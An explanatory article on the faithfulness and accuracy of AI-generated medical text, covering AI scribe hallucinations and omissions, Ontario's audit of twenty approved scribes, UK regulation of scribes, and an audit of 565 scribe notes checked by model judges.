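# Faithfulness and Accuracy of AI-Generated Information in Medicine and Other High-Stakes Fields

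## What faithfulness and accuracy mean, and why errors in medicine are hard to catch

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. One common use in medicine is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. Other systems summarize hospital records or answer questions from doctors and patients, sometimes with citations. Most of this output is sound, but some of it has no basis in the conversation, the record or the medical literature, and readers can seldom identify the unfounded parts from the wording.

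AI-generated text is faithful if it matches its source material and accurate if it is true. It can have either quality without the other.

### Faithful is not the same as true

The source is the material a text should be based on, such as a recorded consultation, a patient's record, or a cited article. Faithfulness is how fully the source supports every statement in the text. Factual accuracy is how far those statements are true of the patient or the world, whatever the source contains.

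| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | A patient reports a cough of three weeks, really has had it that long, and the note has "three weeks". | An interpreter turns an itching throat into a burning one, and the note has "burning". |
| **The source does not support it** | A summary of a news article adds the year of an election. The article never gives the year, but the year is right. | The note describes an examination that nobody carried out. |

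The burning throat example comes from *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), in which three medical students acted out five scripted visits as patient, clinician and interpreter, with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes between Spanish and English. The researchers ran the recordings through two commercial AI scribes. One carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other carried 12. The recordings also included the patient's own Spanish, so whether "burning" counts as faithful depends on whether the source is the whole recording or only the English half. The software did sometimes recover the original. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one of the two notes included it anyway.

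The election-year example comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One model correctly added "2016" to a summary about the London mayoral race, though the article did not mention the year. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they improved the summary. Their counts give some reason for caution, at least for the summarizers of 2020. More than 70% of the machine summaries contained unsupported material, and over 90% of what the models had added from outside the article was wrong. But even a correct addition is worse in a clinical note than in a news summary. If a model adds a drug that people with the patient's disease usually take, and the patient happens to take it, the next reader will still assume that somebody asked the patient about it.

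Hallucination is the field's usual word for output stated as fact that neither the source nor the evidence supports. A fabrication is a hallucination that adds something invented. A standard example is an examination that never took place, which *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 article on the risks of AI scribes, lists among the failures seen in real use. An omission is something important in the source, or in correct care, that the text leaves out.

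Researchers define hallucination differently. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, count any sentence without support in the transcript as a hallucination, and sort these into fabrications, negations (the note denies a relevant fact), unsupported claims about causes, and mix-ups of unrelated topics. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use the word far more broadly, for any misleading medical content that a model generates. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found no agreed definition in the literature and point out that this makes rates hard to compare. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according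 to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist. Some of that spread must come from differences between models and tasks, but some also comes from what each team chose to count.

Older terms are still in use. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in early image research, hallucination meant a welcome ability to fill in detail in a blurry face. Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations in summaries into intrinsic ones, which distort information from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information from elsewhere. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave sharper definitions, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes extrinsic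 output as inconsistent with the model's training data, which is a different test. In *Faithful AI in Medicine*, Xie, Schenck and colleagues (2023) applied both terms to medicine in a review of 40 articles and judged research on the problem to be at an early stage. Their definition of unfaithful output included conflict with "existing knowledge", so it did not separate faithfulness from accuracy.

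### Checking a note, statement by statement

The following consultation and note are invented. The consultation has six lines:

1. The patient has had a dry cough for three weeks.
2. She has had no fever.
3. Penicillin once gave her a rash.
4. The doctor tells her to stop ramipril, her blood-pressure tablet, because it can cause a cough.
5. The doctor prescribes losartan instead, 50 mg once a day.
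6. The doctor asks her to come back in two weeks for a blood-pressure check.

An AI scribe then drafts a note of five sentences. Each one holds a single claim, meaning one statement that a checker can verify by itself. (Real sentences often hold several, and checkers have to split them first.)

| Sentence in the invented note | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has had a dry cough for three weeks. | Supported | Line 1 |
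| She has no fever. | Supported | Line 2 |
| Her lungs are clear on examination. | Absent | Nobody mentions an examination |
| She should continue taking ramipril. | Contradicted | Line 4 is the opposite |
| She will start losartan, 50 mg once a day. | Supported | Line 5 |

The note omits the reaction to penicillin and the return visit. It also reverses the instruction to stop ramipril, so the correct instruction is missing too. Precision is the share of the note's content that is right, and recall is the share of the required content that the note includes.

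- Precision: 3 supported statements out of 5 in the note, or 60%.
- Recall: 3 facts correctly conveyed out of 6 in the consultation, or 50%.

*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, a 2026 evaluation, uses the same arithmetic on nursing notes and reports the hallucination rate as 100% minus precision. For the invented note, that rate would be 40%.

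Describing a note requires both precision and recall. A note that contained only the first sentence would have perfect precision but a recall of one in six. Neither number measures the severity of an error. If the doctor deletes the sentence about the lungs, precision rises to 75%, but the patient is still on the drug that the doctor meant to stop.

Recall also depends on an earlier decision that all six facts belong in the note. A good note leaves out a great deal, and *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes, points out that choosing what to leave out takes clinical judgment. Two careful reviewers could therefore list different omissions. The doctor may also have listened to the patient's chest without commenting on it, in which case the sentence about the lungs is unfaithful to the recording but true of the patient. A checker who has only the recording cannot tell whether this happened.

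### Why the wording gives nothing away

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next word based on the text so far, including any transcript it has to summarize. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of language models as evaluators in healthcare, describes this as estimating the likelihood of sequences of words given a prompt.

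The transcript strongly affects those probabilities, which is why most of a note comes out right. The text the model learned from also affects them. Doctors often write "Her lungs are clear" after a history of cough, which makes it a likely sentence for the model to produce there. No step in the basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the recording.

Training does not necessarily correct for this. Maynez and colleagues note that developers trained most summarizers to maximize the likelihood of a reference summary word by word, and that a summary can score well on this measure while conflicting with the article. Xie and colleagues add that a model continues correct text during training but its own output in use, so an early mistake becomes part of the text from which it generates everything that follows. Many tests also give credit for a lucky guess but none for abstention, in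 which a model declines to answer or states that it does not know.

A model produces supported and unsupported sentences by the same calculation, so it writes both in the same assured clinical prose. Heydari and Alavi note that a fluent, coherent answer is not necessarily accurate. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, a 2026 paper on AI documentation in hospitals, cites one comparison of discharge narratives written by models and by physicians. The model-written narratives had acceptable surface quality, but they contained more errors and scored higher for potential harm.

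One of two common techniques for dealing with this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which first fetches relevant passages, for instance from guidelines, and then has the model answer from them. This gives the answer a source that someone can check. In a urology test that Heydari and Alavi describe, the version with retrieval gave the better response in 88.5% of cases. The model can still misread the passage, and the passage can be wrong.

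A model judge is a language model that grades or verifies another model's output. In the nursing evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4o split each note into claims and checked each claim against the transcript, work that would otherwise take a clinician's time. A judge can make the same kinds of errors as the model it grades, so its verdicts need checking against human ones.

### What makes clinical errors dangerous

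A small word in a clinical note can decide the treatment. Xie and colleagues give the example of a radiology report that reads "There is no left pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the left lung. The summary omits the "no" and reports that the effusion has increased in size, which turns a healthy finding into a worsening disease.

Asgari and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from mock primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups, and had two doctors check each note against its transcript. The doctors marked 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) as hallucinations. Fifty-six of these were negations, mostly in the plan, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. The doctors rated 84 of the 191 as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Omissions were more common,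 at 3.45% of the transcript sentences, but the doctors rated only about one in six of them as major.

In another case from the interpreter experiment, a patient said in Spanish that he or she did not hear well. The interpreter left this out, and one of the notes read "no other hearing problems". In a further case, a clinician asked about bright red blood or black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter passed on only the question about red blood, and the patient answered no. Both notes reported that the patient denied black stools, although the patient had never been asked about them in Spanish.

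Numbers are as easy to get wrong as negations. Kim and colleagues warn that a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction can lead directly to a life-threatening outcome. Overly cautious errors can also do harm. According to *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, an invented contraindication could change what a doctor prescribes. In one of the interpreter scripts, the clinician prescribed a steroid cream for no more than 10 days, but the interpreter left out the limit, and so did one of the two notes. The consultations were mock or scripted, and doctors rated errors as "major" by judging their probable consequences, so these findings don't show how many patients were injured.

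Errors in a note can also persist long after the visit, because doctors reuse text from earlier notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplication came from notes by a different author. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied passages in 173 notes by trainee doctors in an intensive care unit against laboratory results, drug charts and orders. Every note contained copied text, and in 149 of them (86%) that text had at least one error, for a total of 521 errors. These errors had survived in a record that doctors read and reuse every day. A single reviewer did the checking, and only on copied text, so the study does not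 establish whether copied passages are less accurate than typed ones.

People wrote those notes in 2022. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that AI scribes add a new way for errors to enter the same system. A wrong dose in a note may be repeated in the next medication list. If a note omits breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it, and another AI system may use the incomplete note as its source. Its summary could then be completely faithful to the note but wrong about the patient. However, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a 2026 study of emergency departments, found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted notes, though it did not assess whether those notes were accurate.

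Patients are often badly placed to notice errors in medical information. Kim and colleagues write that people who use a chatbot for other purposes frequently know enough to spot a mistake, whereas patients may lack the expertise to assess medical advice. The Alzheimer's review adds that a cognitively impaired patient or an overwhelmed caregiver runs a different risk from a healthy, well-informed adult. Patients can catch some errors because they know what they told the doctor, and Grattan and colleagues cite work in which up to a quarter of patients found errors in their own records. But a patient who notices that their record lists an operation they never had may still not know whether 50 mg is the right dose.

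Clinicians are better equipped to catch errors, and many of those whom Kim and colleagues surveyed had encountered hallucinations in their work. But they still have to find errors written in their own professional language. Omissions are even harder to catch because, as Sorin and Klang put it, "the notes do not show omissions", and reviewing doctors do miss things.

The volume of notes also makes errors hard to catch. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in two months. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues tested, 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated. Those notes averaged 29 sentences, so there were about two hallucinated sentences for every five notes, and one major hallucination for every five or six. The average includes some set-ups that worked badly. One of the two best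 produced a single major hallucination in 25 notes, along with 10 major omissions. Even at that rate, a million notes would contain about 40,000 major hallucinations before anyone corrected them.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and 25 notes are too few to estimate any rate reliably. A newer result suggests that hallucinations have become less of a problem than omissions. According to the 2026 review *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, Grolleau and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 2 of 100 and omissions in 25 of 100.

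Doctors also make mistakes in their notes, so a fair test compares AI notes with theirs. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work that found an average of one error and four omissions per human note. In their own test, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. The whole team worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts. Sorin and Klang cite a comparison of notes from 11 AI scribes with human notes for the same five standardized visits, in which the human notes scored higher for thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

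## Ontario's test of twenty AI note-taking systems

The Canadian province of Ontario runs a program that lets doctors buy AI scribes from approved vendors. To choose the vendors, officials sent each bidder the same two simulated consultations and had medical professionals check the resulting notes. The evaluators found errors in the notes from all 20 vendors that the province later approved. The Auditor General of Ontario published these results in May 2026 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, a wider audit of how the province uses AI.

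### From audio to note

An AI scribe works in stages, and an error at one stage carries over into the next. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers these stages and what can go wrong in them.

1. **Recording.** A phone or a dedicated microphone captures the conversation. Some products then reduce background noise or cut out long silences. A badly placed microphone can lose words before any AI is involved.
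2. **Speech recognition.** A model converts the audio into a transcript, and some products label who is speaking. Drug names, abbreviations, fast speech, unfamiliar accents and speech impairments all make wrong words more likely. The software can also assign a remark to the wrong person.
3. **Writing the note.** A language model turns the transcript into a structured note, usually following a template. Some products mostly copy phrases from the transcript, and others compose new sentences. The model can leave things out, add things, or misread the context, for instance by recording a patient's "what if it's cancer?" as a diagnosis.
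4. **Filing.** The software may add clinical codes, draft a letter to the patient, and enter the note in the record once the clinician approves it.

NHS England advises buyers to ask whether the doctor can see the transcript as well as the note, and how long the supplier keeps the audio. Without the transcript or the audio, a doctor can only check the note for errors from memory.

### When speech recognition invents words

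Most speech recognition errors replace one word with another that sounds similar, but some systems also write whole sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) documented this in Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. They used 13,140 short recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group without it.

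The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Hallucinated text tended to change between runs, while correctly transcribed speech stayed much the same. So they picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and checked those by hand. They found hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because the method missed hallucinations that were identical in both runs.

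Some of the hallucinations were harmless repetitions, but 38% of the hallucinated transcripts contained content the researchers classed as harmful, such as violence, made-up illnesses or false claims of authority. When one speaker described a father and a cat who needed the fire department to rescue them, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". Hallucinations were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of recordings) than for the control group (1.2%), and more likely in recordings with a larger share of silence. Medical consultations also contain plenty of silence, for instance while the doctor types or examines the patient.

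In December 2023, after an update to Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. They found none when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. This comparison favored the competitors, because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper had failed. But in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six services on longer recordings from the same archive and again found hallucinations only in Whisper's transcripts. All the transcripts in that study date from October 2023.

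More recent tests suggest that the problem is no longer specific to Whisper. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about recognizing whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, includes a test on noise, for which the correct output is no text. Two newer models, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and a third, Funasr-ASR, did so for 29.3%. The researchers built the test set themselves and were promoting their own model, which produced text for 4.5%.

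Whisper is still in wide use, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), and developers have trained other speech models on its transcripts. Mei and colleagues cite reporting that Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, had handled more than 7 million doctor visits. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) identified patterns in the model's internal activity associated with hallucination and adjusted them while it ran. On audio without speech, this cut the share of clips for which Whisper large-v3 invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, but slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. An earlier test of the same version, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found a rate of only 40.3% before any fix,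 so the rate depends heavily on the choice of clips. These rates can't be compared with the 1.4%, which came from recordings of people talking.

### What the evaluators found

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, designed the competition in consultation with the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. In the first stage, vendors only had to declare that their products met certain requirements. In the second, officials scored the bids, partly on the notes each product had generated from the two recordings. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health judged whether those notes were accurate and complete.

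Nine of the 20 approved systems fabricated content. Some notes included therapy referrals or orders for blood tests that were not mentioned in the recordings. Others recorded anxiety that nobody had discussed, or stated "no masses found". The last is especially worrying because it looks like the result of an examination and gives the next doctor a reason not to examine the patient.

Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patients' mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. The Auditor General of Ontario counted only those six in the report's chart, under the heading of incomplete information. Omissions therefore appear in the chart as the rarest kind of error, although they were the most common if all seventeen systems are counted.

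The evaluators assessed finished notes, so it is hard to tell where in the process an error arose. A wrong drug name could have come from the speech recognition or the language model. An invented blood test more likely came from the language model, because such a test fits neatly into a treatment plan.

### How the scoring let the errors through

The accuracy of the notes counted for less than any other category in the second stage.

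| Category | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note formats and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total to pass, with no minimum in any category. A presence in Ontario was worth nearly eight times as many points as the accuracy of the notes. The average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if it had scored zero for accuracy. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have earned up to 407 points in the other categories.

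The vendors also ran the accuracy test themselves. They received the recordings, generated the notes offline, and submitted them with a signed statement that the notes were unedited. Because Supply Ontario did not require a live demonstration, a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result, or corrected the note by hand. The auditor general raised this as a risk and did not accuse any vendor of doing it. If some did, their products make more errors in ordinary use than they made in the test.

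As with accuracy, officials took much of the vendors' privacy and security on trust. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* points out that only nine of the 20 vendors provided independent security audits, and that evaluators otherwise relied largely on the vendors' own assurances.

### The replies

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had occurred while the province was reviewing the scribes, not while doctors were using them (quoted in Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). The notes did come from simulated patients, but the test was meant to predict how the products would perform with real ones, and the province approved them after seeing the results.

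The main remaining protection is the doctor's review of the note before signing it. OntarioMD issued guidelines telling doctors to review what the software writes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into requiring such a confirmation in future contracts. A communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk given human review and disciplined procurement. Much of that protection depends on how carefully busy doctors read, which the auditor general did not test.

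Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It considered their weight appropriate when the mandatory and scored criteria were taken together. But in the first stage, vendors only had to declare that they met the requirements. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future competitions and to consider live demonstrations.

A stronger objection to the findings is their age. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) places the testing before the province recommended the 20 scribes in 2024, while the auditor general dates the purchasing arrangement to April 2025. By either date, the tested versions were over a year old when the audit came out, and vendors may since have replaced the underlying models. Whisper's improvement between May and December 2023 shows how quickly such a product can change. Giving the current versions two new recordings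 and watching them run would be an easy way to find out whether the scribes have improved.

### What two recordings can and cannot establish

The test showed that these errors occur in products from many companies. Every vendor had the same recordings, so none did worse because its consultations were harder.

The test did not establish how often the errors happen. "Nine of 20" is the share of products that fabricated something, and each product had two chances to do so. If every vendor submitted one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between 9 and 18 of them (23% to 45%) contained a fabrication, depending on how many of the nine systems fabricated something in both notes. That is not far from Asgari and colleagues' finding of two hallucinated sentences for every five notes.

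The 20 results are also not independent. If the doctor in one recording prescribed a drug whose name is easily confused with another, 12 systems could have got the same word wrong. Their errors would then mostly reflect that one name and would be weak evidence about prescriptions in general.

Two notes are also too few to distinguish a good product from a bad one. If each note is an independent trial, a scribe that fabricates something in half of its notes has a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of producing two clean notes. A scribe that fabricates something in one note out of 20 has a 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, chance of doing so in at least one of the two. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one note in 100 needs about 300 notes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Some other audits have examined hundreds of notes.

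The auditor general also gives no figures for how well doctors would have taken notes on the same two recordings, so the test can't show whether the scribes made the records worse.

### What patients in England noticed

England's statutory watchdog for patients, Healthwatch England, looked into AI scribes after patients complained of errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories from the public. One patient, who was also a healthcare professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually got it corrected, but was told it was a typo. Another, with a communication disability, found that the notes did not match what they had meant to say. A third thought the letter to their GP was more accurate than earlier ones.

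More cases reached the press later, when the Guardian reported on a warning from the watchdog. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* recounts four of them:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told that they had the damage.
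- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant. The doctor had neither prescribed it nor discussed it.

The Next Web concludes that nobody in these cases was misled by a hallucinated fact, only by real sentences that came out slightly wrong. That fits the first two cases, but the Prozac instruction was fabricated. It is also dangerous, because another doctor could conclude from it that the patient was on the drug and prescribe accordingly.

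The stories closely match the Ontario errors: a wrong drug, a missing detail, an invented part of the treatment plan. But people who have had a bad experience are more likely to send in a story, so the 44 stories can't show how often errors occur, and Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Many patients also would not know to check for scribe errors. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of an AI scribe being used, though many of those appointments may not have involved one.

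Doctors who use the software report errors as well. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* describes an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners, 141 of whom used an AI scribe. Forty-five of the users (32%) encountered errors often or always, including 20 who rated the implications as significant to critical. Yet 78 of the 141 (55%) thought the scribe's notes were better than their standard ones. Doctors could prefer the scribe's notes despite occasional errors if those notes are full and their own typed ones are short and hurried.

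### Whether UK scribes must be registered as medical devices

The Ontario audit cites the UK as an example of stricter control. According to the audit, NHS England told health organizations in April 2025 guidance to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The Next Web, however, reports that the MHRA has not classified scribes as medical devices.

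On 29 July 2026, two months after the audit, the UK regulator (MHRA) settled in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that an ordinary AI scribe is not a medical device in Great Britain. Its manufacturer does not have to register it as one. A scribe can be a device if it does more than take notes, or if its maker advertises it as doing more.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
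|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarizes a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation | No |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarizes, but the manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

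A product's regulatory status depends on its intended purpose, which the MHRA determines from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising. The MHRA does not accept a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if the advertising implies the opposite. Hallucinations alone do not change a product's status, although the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against them. An AI scribe that invents an order for blood tests, as some did in Ontario, therefore remains an administrative tool if its maker sells it as one.

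The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar technologies could face different rules depending on how companies market them. The MHRA's examples support this, since the summarizing scribe in the fifth row of the table has the same function as one in the first. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other doctors and patient advocates complain that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

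However, Class I registration would have been a weaker safeguard than the Ontario audit implies, because certification by an outside body is required only from the next class up, Class IIa. Without registration, patients mainly lose the follow-up, since makers of medical devices must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

Scribes that are not medical devices must still meet a clinical safety standard that covers all digital products in the NHS. NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with the MHRA, leaves users responsible for reviewing and approving each note. England therefore relies, much as Ontario does, on vendors' assurances and doctors'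 review of the notes. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examines patient safety risks in England, has since opened an investigation into scribes, as the law firm Mills & Reeve (2026) reported in *AVT*.

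## An audit of 565 notes: how the counting rule changes the error rate

Ontario's evaluators used two recordings, which is too few to show how often AI scribes make mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the resulting 565 notes. They also tested how much the error rate depends on the counting rule. In a sample of 115 notes, a looser rule for what counts as an error raised the share with an error from 27.8% to 96.5%.

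The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. They did not use its products in the audit, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. But they withheld the notes and the names of the three scribes, so nobody else can recheck the figures for each product.

### How the audit worked

No real patients took part. Fifty-seven of the consultations were mock UK primary care visits from the public PriMock57 collection, in which clinicians saw actors. Another 45 were simulated US clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40 and planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of them. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats. The notes date from June and August 2026, mostly August, so the products were current.

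Language models did nearly all the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for one type of error on each of the first 11 passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two model judges, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then compared each of those with the full note and transcript. They had instructions to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so. When they disagreed, a third model decided. The judges upheld 618 of the 5,898 candidates, about one in ten.

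Several passes could find the same mistake, so the 618 findings include many duplicates. The team's best estimate is about 265 distinct errors, though a cruder way of grouping the findings gives between 352 and 529. Counting the notes that contain errors avoids this problem, because each note counts once however many errors it has, and 177 of the 565 notes had at least one.

The 31.3% error rate also depends on which consultations the team chose. The scribes made errors in 43.4% of notes on the UK mock visits, but in only 13.5% of notes on the ten consultations that an author wrote without knowing about the planted details. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Scribe A started from a transcript and didn't have to recognize speech, so its lower rate doesn't show that it is the best product.

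Two clinicians checked small samples of the candidates without knowing which ones the judges had upheld. One, an author of the paper, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. Few of the upheld findings are therefore likely to be false alarms. But the clinicians also considered all 13 candidates in the samples that the judges had rated important but rejected to be real errors. Either the judges rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a supposed error. The samples contained no made-up errors, which could have shown whether the clinicians agreed too readily.

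### What the scribes got wrong

The team sorted most of the findings into 17 groups. The table shows the five largest and two smaller ones.

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | A patient's answer about allergies is inaudible. The note records an aspirin allergy. |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient's name is inaudible. The note uses "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. |
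| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis. The note has the advice but no diagnosis. |
| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | The patient's pain started "yesterday". The note has August 9, 2026. |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | The note of a telephone call describes a rash under physical examination. |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | Reception still has to book a heart tracing (ECG). The note records it as performed. |
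| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | The doctor proposes a thumb splint, then changes it to a wrist brace. The note has "Thumb spica applied". |

The aspirin error occurred in a consultation about chest pain. Aspirin is an early treatment for a heart attack, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. Another note halved a dose of paracetamol, from two 500 mg tablets to one. A third replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, with cetirizine, an antihistamine, perhaps because the names sound alike.

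In the telephone call about the rash, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but could not. A later reader of the note would still conclude that a colleague had looked at the rash. Plans recorded as done are similarly misleading. One doctor discussed a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.

The thumb splint is unusual because the doctor did mention it. A checker who searched the transcript for the words would find them and might pass the sentence. The error fitted none of the published categories. All 11 findings came from a single consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show that a scribe can make this mistake but not how often it happens.

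The scribes invented names and dates partly because the test gave them no patient record. A hospital's system often supplies the patient's name and sex, and a scribe used in a clinic has the date of the visit. Without these two types of error, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. That is not an estimate for real clinics, because access to a record could prevent other errors too. The invented names still matter for the rest of the note, because they show that the scribes filled gaps in the recording with guesses instead of marking the information as missing.

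### The effect of a single instruction

To measure the effect of their counting rule, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again. They kept the notes, transcripts and settings the same and changed only the instruction.

The strict instruction, from the main audit, was to reject a candidate error if the flagged text was at all defensible, or when in doubt. It did not count paraphrases, standard abbreviations, justified clinical inferences or anything clinically unimportant as errors. The lenient instruction was to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

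| Judge and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both judges plus tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction changed 902 verdicts from rejected to upheld, and none the other way. Adding a second judge and a tiebreaker made almost no difference. The choice of model mattered more. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

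The 79.0% is a share of the candidates, not of the sentences or notes. The 12 passes selected candidates broadly, including many borderline cases that a lenient judge could accept. Still, nearly every note in the sample contained something that this judge marked as worth correcting.

No answer key exists to show which instruction gives the right count. The lenient judge upheld everything that the strict panel had upheld, so the strict count includes only errors that count under both rules. Many of the candidates that only the lenient judge upheld are matters of taste. For text under the wrong heading, the share upheld rose from 4.3% under the strict rule to 88.5% under the lenient one. But some of the candidates that the strict panel rejected were serious. In one, the doctor had explained that a rash that does not fade under pressure can be a sign of meningitis. The note recorded such a rash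 as if the doctor had seen it, although the patient's rash did fade. The independent clinician graded this error critical.

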